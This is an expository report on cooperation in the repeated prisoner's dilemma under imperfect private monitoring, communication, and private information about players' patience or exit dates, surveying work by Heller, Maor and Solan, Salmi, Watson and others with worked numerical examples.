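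Suppose 40% of signals are wrong, which is too many for the one-round rules above. In a phase of 100 rounds, a cooperator produces about 40 bad signals and a defector about 60. A player who treats more than 50 bad signals as defection will misjudge the rival in only about 2 or 3% of phases. The rival can't track the count and start defecting when it looks safe, because the rival can't see the player's signals and, since errors are independent, can't infer them from their own.

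*Efficiency in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring* shows that players can sustain nearly full cooperation even when their signals are inaccurate and correlated. The result requires that a player's own action reveal more about the rival's signal than the player's own signal does.

In most other games, belief-free equilibria cannot produce every payoff that the folk theorem allows, even if signals are almost perfect. Olszewski explains this with a bound on payoffs. If a player must remain willing to take any of several actions, the rival can't promise the player more than the player would get from the worst of them. The bound matters little in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player whose rival cooperates gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so the rival can still promise 3. In other games, the worst action may give the players far less than they want.

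Later work therefore uses strategies in which beliefs matter in some rounds but not at the start of each long block. In 2006, Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski proved a folk theorem for general games with any number of players, provided that the players' payoffs can vary independently and that each player's private signals are almost perfect. Takuo Sugaya's 2022 theorem does not require accurate signals, communication between players or a public random draw. It covers almost all monitoring structures in which each player has enough different signals. Both theorems hold as the players' δ approaches 1.

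### Telling each other what they saw

If the players can announce their signals, they have a shared history again. Olivier Compte proved a folk theorem for this case in 1998, as did Michihiro Kandori and Matsushima. But the players must have no reason to lie. They would invent complaints if complaining earned them a payment, and keep quiet if it started a price war that hurt everyone.

*Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) describes these equilibria as ones in which a player's reports don't affect their own payoff. Suppose 10% of signals are wrong, and B reports a bad signal about A. The players could then switch to future play that lowers A's total payoff by 1.25 and leaves B's unchanged. Defecting raises the probability of such a report by 0.8, so A loses 1 on average from the switch, which offsets the gain of 1 from defecting. If A cooperates, A loses an average of 0.125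 per round because of wrong signals, and each player again averages 2.875.

Delaying the reports raises this payoff, as it did when the accountant reported every two rounds. If the players report only after every second round and punish A only when both of B's signals were bad, an honest A is punished 1% of the time, and one defection raises this to 9%. The punishment must then reduce A's payoff by 12.5, and the average payoff is about 2.94, ignoring discounting between the two rounds. With three rounds, the punishment must reduce A's payoff by 125 and the average payoff is about 2.96, so the players need much more patience for each further gain. In larger groups, what A loses can go to a player who had no part in the report, so it need not be wasted.

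Communication does not help if every punishment also hurts the person who complains. Bhaskar and van Damme show this for fruit traders who meet only twice. The only way to punish a cheat is to trade less or not at all in the second round, which also hurts the complainer. A trader who receives bad fruit believes that it spoiled on the way and that the partner is ready to trade again. Complaining would only mean losing a profitable exchange, so nobody complains, and sending bad fruit goes unpunished.

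In groups, members may also have to work out who cheated. Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, studies players on a network whose payoffs depend only on their own and their neighbours' actions. A player notices when a neighbour deviates but may not know which one. The players can talk to everyone in the network. Laclau proves that a folk theorem holds for all payoffs of this kind if and only if, for any two players, some third player is a neighbour of one but not of the other. That third player can clear one suspect by reporting whether anything changed. A circle of five players meets this condition. In a circle of four, players on opposite sides have the same two neighbours, so nobody can tell their deviations apart. The condition also fails when all players are neighbours, because any third player is then a neighbour of both suspects.

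The folk theorems show that patient players can often cooperate without talking, but talking can still help them. Heller cites Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna (2016), who study oligopolies with private signals. They show that under some plausible kinds of monitoring, firms that exchange messages can collude more than in any equilibrium without messages, even though the messages cost nothing and nobody can verify them.

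### Are these equilibria stable?

Heller objects that belief-free equilibria are easily disrupted. Imagine a large population in which pairs of people play the repeated game, and more successful strategies gradually spread. At first, everyone follows the one-round rules with 10% errors. Then a few people start defecting in every round. The table shows each strategy's average payoff against each kind of opponent.

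| | Against someone following the rules | Against someone who always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Following the rules | 2.875 | 0.375 |
| Always defecting | 2.875 | 1 |

People who follow the rules and people who always defect do equally well against rule-followers, because the rules make everyone indifferent between the two strategies. Defectors do better against defectors than rule-followers do, since rule-followers keep forgiving. Defectors therefore earn more on average as soon as there are any, and their share grows until nobody cooperates. This starts slowly, because their advantage is proportional to their share of the population. When they make up 1% of it, they earn only about 0.006 more per round.

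Heller proves that this is a general problem. In the prisoner's dilemma and many other games, every belief-free equilibrium is open to a series of such invasions that ends in a stable strategy, unless the players repeat a stage-game equilibrium without randomising. In the prisoner's dilemma, only permanent defection survives. The result extends to equilibria with review phases, including Matsushima's and Sugaya's. Bhaskar and Obara's equilibria are also unstable, because the players choose at random between two plans, one of which is permanent defection.

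A related objection is that someone who is exactly indifferent has no reason to let a meaningless signal decide what to do. Wolitzky points out that if players' tastes vary a little from day to day, these variations should settle the choice instead. The punishments would then no longer depend on the signals. Bhaskar, George Mailath and Stephen Morris have studied whether belief-free equilibria can survive such variations, but Wolitzky describes the issue as subtle and not fully understood. Equilibria based on an initial random choice are less exposed to this objection, and Heller notes that they can survive small variations in taste.

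Some cooperative equilibria are still stable if the players' signals are sufficiently correlated, because they give each player a strict reason to follow them. According to Heller, equilibria with communication also pass a fairly mild test of stability, because players have strict reasons for their moves and are indifferent only about their reports. Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi showed in 2013 that belief-free equilibria are generally the only ones that survive every small change in how the players observe each other. Heller takes the two results together to suggest that permanent defection is the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that is robust both to such changes and to small groups who behave differently.

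Heller leaves open whether some new kind of strategy could make cooperation stable when signals are independent and the players can't talk. If none can, firms whose private signals are only weakly correlated could collude only by communicating, which would give antitrust authorities another reason to look for communication between competitors.

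## Not knowing how patient the other player is

Suppose that both players see every move, but each knows only their own δ. The two workshop partners are in this position if one of them may soon leave for a job in another city. Even though each sees every hour the other works, a partner who cooperates in the first round with a rival who always meant to defect gets 0 instead of 1.

### How much risk a player accepts

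Maor and Solan give each player two possible plans, grim trigger or permanent defection. The table shows a player's total payoff from each.

| | Rival follows grim trigger | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player follows grim trigger | 3/(1 − δ) | δ/(1 − δ) |
| Player always defects | 4 + δ/(1 − δ) | 1/(1 − δ) |

As in Sekiguchi's model, grim trigger gains a player (3δ − 1)/(1 − δ) against a rival who follows it too, and costs 1 against a rival who always defects. If p is the probability that the rival follows grim trigger, the player is willing to follow it when p × (3δ − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − p, which simplifies to

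p ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

This is the player's belief threshold, the lowest probability of facing a cooperative rival at which the player will cooperate. Sekiguchi's players choose grim trigger with this same probability when signals contain no errors. Here nobody randomises, and the player is unsure whether the rival will cooperate because they don't know how patient the rival is.

No other plan does better than these two. The first round shows which plan the rival is following. If both players cooperated, a player does best to keep cooperating if δ is at least 1/3. A player who has defected faces defection forever.

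| δ | Gain if the rival is cooperative | Loss if not | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 1 | 0.06 |

A player who cooperates with a rival who always defects loses the same amount however patient the player is, because the whole loss falls in the first round. The gain from cooperating with a rival who reciprocates comes later, so it is larger for a patient player, who will therefore cooperate even when the rival is more likely to defect. At δ = 0.9, a player stands to lose 1 or gain 17, and cooperates even if nine in ten rivals always defect.

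Players may also be unsure of their own δ, for example because they don't know how long they will stay. Maor (2010) extends the analysis to this case in a thesis with the same title as the later joint paper. If the uncertainty is independent of the rival's plan, the threshold is 1 divided by the average of 2δ/(1 − δ). A player whose δ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 has a threshold of 0.1, while a player whose δ is certainly 0.7 has a threshold of 0.21. The first threshold is lower because the chance of a long future raises the average more than the equal chance of a short one lowers it.

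### When cooperation is an equilibrium

A player's choice of plan can depend on their own δ and on their beliefs about the rival. Maor and Solan call the circumstances in which a player follows grim trigger that player's cooperation event. They look for a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's plan is a best reply given what that player knows and believes. A pair of cooperation events gives such an equilibrium if and only if three conditions hold for each player:

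- The player cooperates only with a δ of at least 1/3. Below that level, the belief threshold is above 1, so even a rival who is certain to cooperate is not worth cooperating with.
- Whenever the player cooperates, they believe that the rival will cooperate with a probability at or above their threshold. Otherwise they would rather defect.
- Whenever the player defects, that probability is at or below their threshold. Otherwise they would rather cooperate.

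If both players know both discount factors, each knows what the other will do, so the probability of cooperation is always 0 or 1. The conditions then require only that each player cooperates exactly when the other does, and that neither cooperates unless both have a δ of at least 1/3. Permanent defection by everyone always meets the conditions, because a player who expects no cooperation has no reason to cooperate.

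In one of Maor and Solan's examples, each player's δ is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 with equal probability, independently of the rival's. The belief thresholds for these values are 3/2, 1/2 and 1/6, respectively. Because a belief can't exceed 1, players with a δ of 1/4 always defect.

Suppose all players with a δ of 1/2 or 3/4 cooperate. The chance of meeting a cooperative rival is then 2/3, which is above the thresholds for both types, so this is an equilibrium. Now suppose only players with a δ of 3/4 cooperate. The chance falls to 1/3, which is still high enough for them to cooperate but too low for players with a δ of 1/2, who defect. This is also an equilibrium, so two players with a δ of 1/2 will cooperate in one equilibrium and defect in the other.

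| Average payoff per round to a player with | 1/2 and 3/4 cooperate | Only 3/4 cooperates | Nobody cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1/4 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1 |
| δ = 1/2 | 2.17 | 1.50 | 1 |
| δ = 3/4 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 1 |
| Probability that both cooperate | 4/9 | 1/9 | 0 |

All players do best in the equilibrium where the most players cooperate, including the impatient ones, who get 4 in the first round from each cooperative rival. Maor and Solan suggest that players could settle on this equilibrium by talking beforehand or through a mediator.

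Other beliefs can rule out the smaller equilibrium. Suppose players with a δ of 1/2 believe that the rival's δ is 3/4 with probability 2/3 and 1/2 otherwise. If only players with a δ of 3/4 cooperated, those with a δ of 1/2 would expect cooperation with probability 2/3. They would then want to cooperate too, which violates the condition for players who defect.

A more patient player does not always cooperate more. In another example, a player with a δ of 3/4 is certain that the rival's δ is 1/4, while a player with a δ of 1/2 is certain that the rival's is also 1/2. Only players with a δ of 1/2 can cooperate, because those with a δ of 3/4 expect a rival who never cooperates.

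### Beliefs about beliefs

Two patient players may fail to cooperate even if one of them is certain that the other is patient. Suppose A and B both have a δ of 0.5, and A is certain of B's δ. But B thinks there is a 70% chance that A is impatient, and A knows this. B defects, so A defects too. The same can happen if B is confident that A is patient but A wrongly believes that B is not, or if B believes that A believes this, and so on. Cooperation therefore seems to need an endless list of conditions, one for each level of belief.

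The three conditions replace this list, because each player's estimate of what the rival will do already takes into account what the rival believes. Maor and Solan also show how to find the largest possible cooperation events step by step:

1. Start with every combination of a discount factor and beliefs in which δ is at least 1/3.
2. Remove each combination in which the player gives too low a probability to the rival being among those that remain.
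3. Repeat the check, since each removal leaves fewer cooperative rivals, and stop when there is nothing more to remove.

Players who remain at the end are confident enough to cooperate. The others dropped out because they expected too few cooperative rivals. There are no more cooperative rivals at the end than when they dropped out, so they are right to defect.

The construction uses common p-belief, an approximate version of common knowledge that Monderer and Samet introduced in 1989. A fact is common p-belief if everyone assigns it a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. Maor and Solan let the required probability depend on the player's own discount factor δ. In their largest equilibrium, players follow grim trigger when they believe strongly enough that there is common belief, in this sense, that both discount factors are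 at least 1/3.

### A tiny error that moves the cutoff

If both discount factors are known, players can cooperate whenever both are at least 1/3. Maor and Solan show that this cutoff rises to 1/2 even when each player knows the rival's discount factor almost exactly.

In their example, each player believes that the rival's δ lies within a small distance ε of their own, with every value in that range equally likely. If ε is 0.01, a player with a δ of 0.34 believes that the rival's δ lies between 0.33 and 0.35. The chance that it is at least 1/3 is only 0.83, which is below the player's belief threshold of 0.97, so the player defects. By the same calculation, everyone with a δ below about 0.343 defects.

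Players just above 0.343 now have a new problem. Almost half of the rivals they might be facing have a δ below 0.343 and will defect. These players therefore drop out too, which raises the cutoff again. If only players above a cutoff c still cooperate, the next cutoff x is the point where the chance of a cooperative rival equals the belief threshold:

(x + ε − c)/(2ε) = (1 − x)/(2x), or x = c + ε(1/x − 2).

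Each step raises the cutoff as long as x is below 1/2.

| Number of steps | Lowest δ among players still willing to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.343 |
| 2 | 0.351 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| about 25 | 0.45 |
| about 64 | 0.49 |
| no limit | 0.50 |

A smaller error makes the steps smaller but does not change where they end. Players at the cutoff always think the rival is equally likely to be above or below it. They are willing to cooperate only if their belief threshold is at most 1/2, which requires a δ of at least 1/2. Players with a δ of at least 1/2 can cooperate because each has at least an even chance of facing a cooperative rival.

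Suppose two players both have a δ of 0.45. A knows that B's δ is at least 0.44, and knows that B knows A's is at least 0.43. Each further level of knowledge lowers the guaranteed minimum by 0.01, so at the twelfth level it is 0.33, below the threshold of 1/3. In this model, the players cannot cooperate by following grim trigger from the first round, even though both are patient enough and both know this through the eleventh level.

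The result holds for any symmetric distribution of beliefs around the player's own δ that gives no single value a positive probability. Maor's thesis shows that it also holds if players ignore very small gains from deviating. The cutoff then falls slightly below 1/2, but it does not approach 1/3 as the error shrinks.

Harsanyi and Selten's older concept of risk dominance also uses even odds. It has players in a symmetric game choose the action that does better against a rival who is equally likely to take either one. *Prisoners' other Dilemma* proposes a related measure of how risky cooperation is, which compares it with permanent defection, the only completely safe equilibrium. In the running example, when δ is 1/2, grim trigger and permanent defection do equally well against a rival who is equally likely to play either.

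### Being nearly sure of the exact value

Knowing the rival's δ to within 0.01 is different from being 99% sure of its exact value. Suppose each player's δ is either 0.25 or 0.4, and the four combinations are equally likely. Each player receives a signal about the rival's δ, and there is a 99% chance that both signals are correct. A player with a δ of 0.4 will cooperate only if the probability that the rival cooperates is at least 0.75. If this player's signal says the rival's δ is also 0.4, there is a 99% chance that the rival is patient and has received the same signal. Two patient players can therefore cooperate 99% of the time, even though their δ is well below 1/2.

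The example follows one in Maor's thesis. To explain when such cooperation is possible, Maor and Solan compare two definitions of almost complete information.

Under the weaker definition, information is almost complete if the true discount factors are very likely to be common p-belief for a p close to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma and other games with two actions per player, this is enough for an approximate equilibrium in which players cooperate in nearly all the circumstances where they could if they knew both discount factors. The equilibrium is approximate in that a player may gain a little by deviating, but no more. The example with a small error around the player's own δ doesn't meet this definition, because players never give a high probability to any exact value.

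The weaker definition still allows rare circumstances in which players' beliefs are far from the truth. In games with more actions, these circumstances can rule out every equilibrium, exact or approximate, in which players choose between grim trigger and permanent punishment. The stronger definition therefore requires each player to be nearly sure, in all circumstances, that some pair of discount factors is nearly common belief. Maor and Solan prove that this requirement restores continuity in larger two-player games as well. If the players also start from the same prior probabilities, and there are at most countably many possible discount factors, a possible error of ε makes them fail to cooperate with a probability below 3ε.

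### A third action

Larger games are harder because an impatient player may have a more profitable action than defecting. Suppose players have a third action, grabbing, which earns 6 against a cooperator but 0 against a defector. With known discount factors, cooperation now requires a δ of at least (6 − 3)/(6 − 1) = 0.6.

Suppose both players' discount factors are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so that 40% of rivals have a δ of at least 0.6. These patient players are confident enough to cooperate with each other, because the belief threshold at δ = 0.6 is only 1/3, which is below 40%. But an impatient player would rather grab than defect. Grabbing earns 2 more than defecting against a cooperator and 1 less against a defector, so it is the better choice when more than a third of rivals cooperate.

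Restricting cooperation to more patient players doesn't help. If the cutoff were 0.7, for example, 30% of rivals would cooperate, and a player with a δ of 0.65 would want to cooperate too, because their threshold is 0.27. Maor and Solan prove that no pair of cooperation events works in this game except the empty one, in which neither player ever cooperates.

In a milder version, grabbing earns 5, and each δ is again 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 with equal probability. Impatient players now grab only if more than half of rivals cooperate. The larger equilibrium fails because two thirds of rivals would cooperate, but the smaller one remains because only a third would. The step-by-step construction no longer gives an equilibrium in such games, since the players it removes may not want to defect.

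This difficulty disappears under a weaker standard called rationalizability, which requires only that players can justify their plans by some consistent chain of beliefs. A player can always justify permanent defection by expecting the rival to defect, so the condition on players who defect is unnecessary.

### When defections may also go unseen

In the analysis so far, a cooperative player discovers an uncooperative rival after one round. Discovery takes longer when monitoring is weaker. The derivation below is this report's own and combines unknown patience with the detection probability q.

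Suppose an accountant inspects each round with probability q and then shows both players what each of them did. There are no false alarms, and players do not see their payoffs. As before, each player either follows grim trigger or always defects. On average, the number of rounds up to and including the first inspection, with later rounds discounted, is

M = 1/(1 − δ(1 − q)).

When one player always defects and the other follows grim trigger, the defector gets 4 instead of 1 during these rounds, and the other player gets 0 instead of 1.

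| | Rival follows grim trigger | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player follows grim trigger | 3/(1 − δ) | 1/(1 − δ) − M |
| Player always defects | 1/(1 − δ) + 3M | 1/(1 − δ) |

With probability p of a cooperative rival, grim trigger is at least as good when

p × [2/(1 − δ) − 3M] ≥ (1 − p) × M.

Substituting for M gives

p ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δq).

The belief threshold is the earlier threshold divided by q. When p is 1, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2q), the requirement found earlier for the case where detection may fail.

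At δ = 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.06 to 0.56 as q falls from 1 to 0.1. With certain detection, the player risks 1 to win 17. With q = 0.1, M is 5.3, so the player risks 5.3 to win 4.2. Slow detection increases both the gain from defecting against a cooperator and the loss from cooperating with a defector.

| Detection probability q | Threshold at δ = 0.5 | Threshold at δ = 0.9 | Threshold at δ = 0.99 |
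|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | none | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | none | none | 0.51 |

Mixing the two plans, for example by defecting for a few rounds and then cooperating, does not help. Until the first inspection, the player learns nothing and faces the same choice in every round. Cooperating lowers the current payoff by 1. It raises later payoffs, by 2δ/(1 − δ), only if there is an inspection and the rival is cooperative. Cooperating is therefore best in every round before the inspection if pq × 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, and defecting is best otherwise. After the inspection, a player who has found a cooperative rival does best to keep cooperating if δ is at least 1/(1 + 2q), and in all other cases both players defect.

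The result depends on how inspections work. Suppose instead that the accountant catches each defection separately with probability q and reports only cheating. Each round without a report then raises the player's belief that the rival is cooperative. Defecting once and then cooperating can be better than either plan, because two defections are more likely to lead to a report than one, which shortens the time the player is exploited. At δ = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the player must believe the rival is cooperative with a probability of at least 0.64, instead of 0.56, to cooperate from the start. A patient player who begins by defecting would also want to switch to cooperation after enough rounds without a report, so the two simple plans no longer form an equilibrium.

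With full inspections, the three conditions still apply, using the new threshold. In the example with a δ of 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, the larger equilibrium requires a detection probability q of at least 3/4, and the smaller one requires at least 1/2. Two players who know they both have a δ of 3/4 can cooperate with a q of only 1/6. For the smaller equilibrium, not knowing the rival's patience therefore triples the q they need.

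The jump in the cutoff also gets larger when measured in time. If players know each other's δ only to within a tiny error, the threshold must again be at most 1/2 at the cutoff, which gives δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

| Detection probability q | Lowest δ if known exactly | Lowest δ if known almost exactly | Expected rounds in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.5 and 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 6 and 11 |
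| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 51 and 101 |

When detection is unlikely, a very small doubt about the rival's patience nearly doubles the expected length of the relationship that cooperation requires.

### Punishments that protect the honest player

Grim trigger treats both players alike after a defection, so a player who cooperates with a defector loses 1 in that round and then loses all future cooperation. Chassang and Takahashi (2011), in *Robustness to incomplete information in repeated games*, showed that other strategies work better when a player has doubts about the other.

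Chassang and Takahashi consider players who are almost certain of the payoffs in each round. In rare rounds, though, one player may have a strong private reason to defect, and the other may get only an unclear hint of it. A player who suspects that the other is tempted may defect to avoid being the only one to cooperate. The other may anticipate this and defect first, and so on. Chassang and Takahashi distinguish the predatory motive to exploit a cooperator from the preemptive motive to avoid being exploited by a defector.

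With known payoffs, grim trigger requires only that the value of future cooperation outweigh the predatory motive. For grim trigger to be robust to small doubts, that value must outweigh the sum of both motives. In the running example, each motive is worth 1, so the required δ rises from 1/3 to above 1/2. The payoff to a lone cooperator now matters too. If it were −3 instead of 0, the threshold with known payoffs would still be 1/3, but grim trigger would be robust only for δ above 5/7, or about 0.71.

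Under what Chassang and Takahashi call selective punishment, only the player who deviated suffers. If A alone defects, A must then cooperate while B defects. The players then return to mutual cooperation, either at once or after a random number of rounds. If A refuses to cooperate, the punishment starts again. If both defect when they should have cooperated, they defect forever. The next table compares total payoffs under grim trigger and one-round selective punishment at δ = 0.4.

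| Choice in this round | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, under grim trigger | 5.00 | 0.67 |
| Defect, under grim trigger | 4.67 | 1.67 |
| Cooperate, under selective punishment | 5.00 | 2.40 |
| Defect, under selective punishment | 4.80 | 1.67 |

Under grim trigger, a player who expects the rival to defect should defect too. But selective punishment gives a player who cooperates with a defector 4 in the next round. In the running example, this makes cooperating better whatever the rival does, as long as δ is above 1/3.

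Doubt can also reverse the effect of a change in payoffs. Suppose two firms in a joint venture come to depend on each other more. Each firm then gains less by withdrawing first, which makes cooperation easier to sustain under grim trigger if payoffs are known. But each firm also loses more if its partner withdraws first. If this loss grows faster than the gain shrinks, greater dependence makes cooperation harder to sustain once the firms have small doubts about each other.

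In this model, temptations are new in each round, or at least become public soon afterwards. A permanently impatient rival is a different problem, because selective punishment works only if the deviator will accept a payoff of 0 for one round in return for later cooperation, and a player with a δ of 0.2 will not. Maor and Solan agree that grim trigger is not always the best way to cooperate, because players can sometimes use the first round to signal their patience.

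### Knowing when one will leave

A player's patience can also change at a date that only that player knows. An employee who has accepted another job may behave as before for months, but has no reason to cooperate on the last day. If the employee and a colleague both know the date, cooperation unravels backward from that day. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) studies what happens when each player knows only their own date.

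In Salmi's model, the game ends when either player leaves. Each player stays for another round with probability s, independently of the other, and there is no other discounting. Both players cooperate until their own last round, unless someone has defected. With the payoffs of the running example, this is an equilibrium if s² is at least 1/3, or s is at least about 0.58. Since s² is the probability that both stay, the condition is the same as if neither player knew when either of them would leave.

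A player's critical choice comes in the round before their last. Cooperating means giving up 1 now. In return, the rival, who doesn't know that the player is about to leave, will cooperate in the next round unless that round is also the rival's last or the rival has already left. The chance that neither happens is s², and the rival's cooperation is worth 3 to the player, so cooperating is worthwhile when 3s² ≥ 1.

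This reasoning fails if the players are likely to leave together. Suppose their exit dates are the same with probability α. When a player is one round from leaving and the rival is still there, the odds that they share a date are up to twice as high as at the start. If α is 1/2, the chance that the rival will stay longer is then at most about 1/3, which is slightly too low. The simple strategy therefore works only if α is below 1/2.

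Salmi's main result is that players can still cooperate most of the time at any α below 1, if their exit dates are usually far enough away. They do this by choosing at random when to stop cooperating. In a simpler version, a firm is going to close, and each of two colleagues has a 90% chance of learning the date. A colleague who doesn't know the date cooperates until the other defects. A colleague who knows the date always defects in the last round and may start up to four rounds earlier. The table shows how likely each colleague is to still be willing to cooperate, if the other has not defected.

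| Rounds left after this one | Chance that the colleague still cooperates |
|---|---|
| 5 or more | 100% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 0 | 10% |

An informed colleague who cooperates gives up 1 now and gains 3 in the next round if the other cooperates in both rounds. In the last rounds, the chance of this is always one third (33% after 100%, 30% after 90%, and so on), so the informed colleague is indifferent and willing to choose at random. Each round of cooperation makes it more likely that the other does not know the date, which keeps cooperation worthwhile for a little longer. Cooperation declines only in the last five rounds, however long the firm survives.

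In *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known* (1999), Neyman had found that even less doubt can make cooperation possible. The players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin and nearly always know it exactly, so the departure from common knowledge is tiny. In Maor and Solan's example, a tiny departure from common knowledge of the discount factors made cooperation impossible for players with a δ between 1/3 and 1/2. In both cases a small doubt can spread through the players' beliefs about each other, but players near a known end doubt that their rival will defect, while players in Maor and Solan's example doubt that their rival will cooperate.

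Salmi concludes that organisations may do better to tell employees privately that they are leaving than to announce departures to everyone. Employees who know that they are leaving, but not whether their colleagues are, still have a reason to help one another.

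## Learning about the other player's patience during play

Players can learn about each other's patience as they play. Giving something up now to get cooperation later is worth more to a patient player than to an impatient one, so each can judge the other's patience by what the other is willing to give up.

### One round of sacrifice

Maor and Solan give an example in which the players can't cooperate from the start, but a single sacrifice makes cooperation possible. Both players know that A's δ is 1/2. B's δ is 1/2 with probability p and 1/4 otherwise, and only B knows which. If p is below A's belief threshold of 1/2, A won't follow grim trigger from the first round, so B has no reason to either.

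The players can instead use the first round as a test, in which A defects and B cooperates if patient and defects if impatient. If B cooperated, both ignore A's first move and follow grim trigger from the second round on. If B defected, both defect forever. The table shows B's total payoff.

| B's δ | Cooperate in the first round | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1/4 | at most 13/12 ≈ 1.08 | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 |

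A patient B gets 0 in the first round and 3 in every later round. An impatient B could imitate this and then defect in the second round, which would bring 0, then 4, then 1 in every later round. That is worth less than defecting from the start. (The preprint gives the impatient player's payoff from defecting as 2, which is the value for a δ of 1/2. The correct value, 4/3, leads to the same conclusion.)

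A takes no risk in the test, so the test works however small p is. But it lowers a patient B's total payoff. At a δ of 1/2, B gets 3 instead of the 6 that immediate cooperation would bring. At a δ of 0.9, B gets 27 instead of 30.

In the running example, the test separates players who prefer to keep cooperating from those who don't. B gives up 1 to get A's cooperation in the next round, which is worth 3 to B. Even if B plans to cheat in that round, the sacrifice is worthwhile only if δ is above 1/3, and a player with such a δ prefers to keep cooperating anyway.

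If both players' patience is in doubt, they can take turns cooperating alone before they cooperate together. Suppose each has a δ of 1/2 with probability p and 1/4 otherwise. A patient B cooperates alone in the first round, a patient A answers by cooperating alone in the second, and both cooperate from the third round on. B loses 1 by going first. If A is patient too, B gets 3 extra in the second round and 2 extra in each later round, for a present value of 2.5. B is therefore willing to go first if p is at least 0.4, compared with 0.5 if both have to cooperate in the first round.

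The sacrifice can also take place outside the game. In *Investing in cooperation*, Lie-Panis and Hilbe study a trader who meets a new partner in each round and whose δ is private. Suppose being trusted is worth 1 to the trader and repaying the trust costs 0.9. Only a trader with a δ of at least 0.9 repays it. Suppose the trader can first pay for equipment that lowers the cost to 0.5. A trader with a δ of 0.75 will pay up to 0.75 for it and then repay every partner. A trader with a δ of 0.25 would cheat even with the equipment, so doesn't buy it. If partners can see the equipment, they can choose to trust only traders who have it.

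### Small stakes first

Partners can also limit what they risk in a test by starting with low stakes. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies two partners who are unsure of each other, jointly set the stakes, and can each betray the other at any time. If the stakes start low, a partner who is going to cheat may do so while the other has little to lose. But if the stakes then rise too fast, the cheat will wait until they are higher.

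In *Starting small in project choice*, Hua and Watson (2022) work out this trade-off for a principal, such as a manager, and an agent, such as a new employee. In each round, the principal chooses a stake s between 0 and 1. If the agent cooperates, both get s. If the agent betrays the principal, the agent gets s times x, the principal loses s times c, and the relationship ends. Only the agent knows x. An agent with an x of at most 1/(1 − δ) can be trusted at full stakes, while one with a higher x must betray at some point. All agents have the same δ here, but Hua and Watson note that those with a higher x are in effect less patient.

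Let s₁ be the stake in this round, s₂ the stake in the next round, and V what the agent expects from the next round on. A trustworthy agent keeps cooperating if

s₁x ≤ s₁ + δV.

An untrustworthy agent betrays now instead of one round later if

s₁x ≥ s₁ + δs₂x, or s₂/s₁ ≤ (1 − 1/x)/δ.

Suppose δ is 0.9, trustworthy agents have an x of 5, and untrustworthy ones have an x of 20. The stake can grow by at most 5.6% per round. If it starts at 0.26 and grows at this rate, it reaches 0.42 in round 10, 0.72 in round 20 and 1 in round 26. An untrustworthy agent gets a total of 5.2 by betraying in any of these rounds, so it has no reason to wait.

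Suppose that four in ten agents are trustworthy, that c is 10, and that all untrustworthy agents betray in the first round. The table shows how well the principal does with different opening stakes.

| Opening stake | Increases before full stakes | Principal's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 0.50 | 13 | −0.03 |
| 0.26 | 25 | 0.23 |
| 0.12 | 40 | 0.17 |

If the relationship started at full stakes, the principal would do better not to trust anyone. Starting at about a quarter of full stakes makes the relationship worthwhile, but starting much lower wastes too much time with trustworthy agents.

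The plan's weakness is that after one round of cooperation, the principal knows that the agent is trustworthy, and both would like to move to full stakes at once. But an untrustworthy agent who expects this will cooperate in the first round and betray in the second, for a total of about 18 instead of 5.2. The principal must therefore stick to the slow schedule even after learning that the agent is trustworthy.

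Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) characterises the most efficient equilibria, in which the partners reveal their types quickly. Trustworthy partners can cooperate in this model however pessimistic they are about each other at first. His 1999 paper considers only plans that the partners would not want to rewrite later, and under these plans they reveal their types more slowly.

Hua and Watson also let the principal revise the plan. With very short rounds, the stakes still start small and rise gradually to the maximum, and cooperation is possible whatever the share of untrustworthy agents. The example suggests why even a pessimistic principal can gain. If an untrustworthy agent waits until round 9 or later to betray, the principal has already gained more than she loses from the betrayal.

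In these models, the players differ in what they gain by cheating. Maor and Solan describe a 2008 paper by Blonski and Probst as the closest to their own, because in that paper the discount factors themselves are private. Its players choose among several levels of trust and can build trust gradually. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan later tested this gradual building of trust in the laboratory.

### Partners who can leave

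A slow start can also deter cheating when players can leave for a new partner who knows nothing of their past. If new partners in the running example cooperated from the first round, someone could cheat each partner in turn and get 4 in every round. Suppose instead that new partners always defect in their first round together and cooperate afterwards. Someone who cheats and leaves then gains 1 in the current round but gets 1 instead of 3 in the next, so cheating brings no net gain if δ is at least 1/2. The threshold is the same for partners who stay together and punish a deviation with one round of mutual defection.

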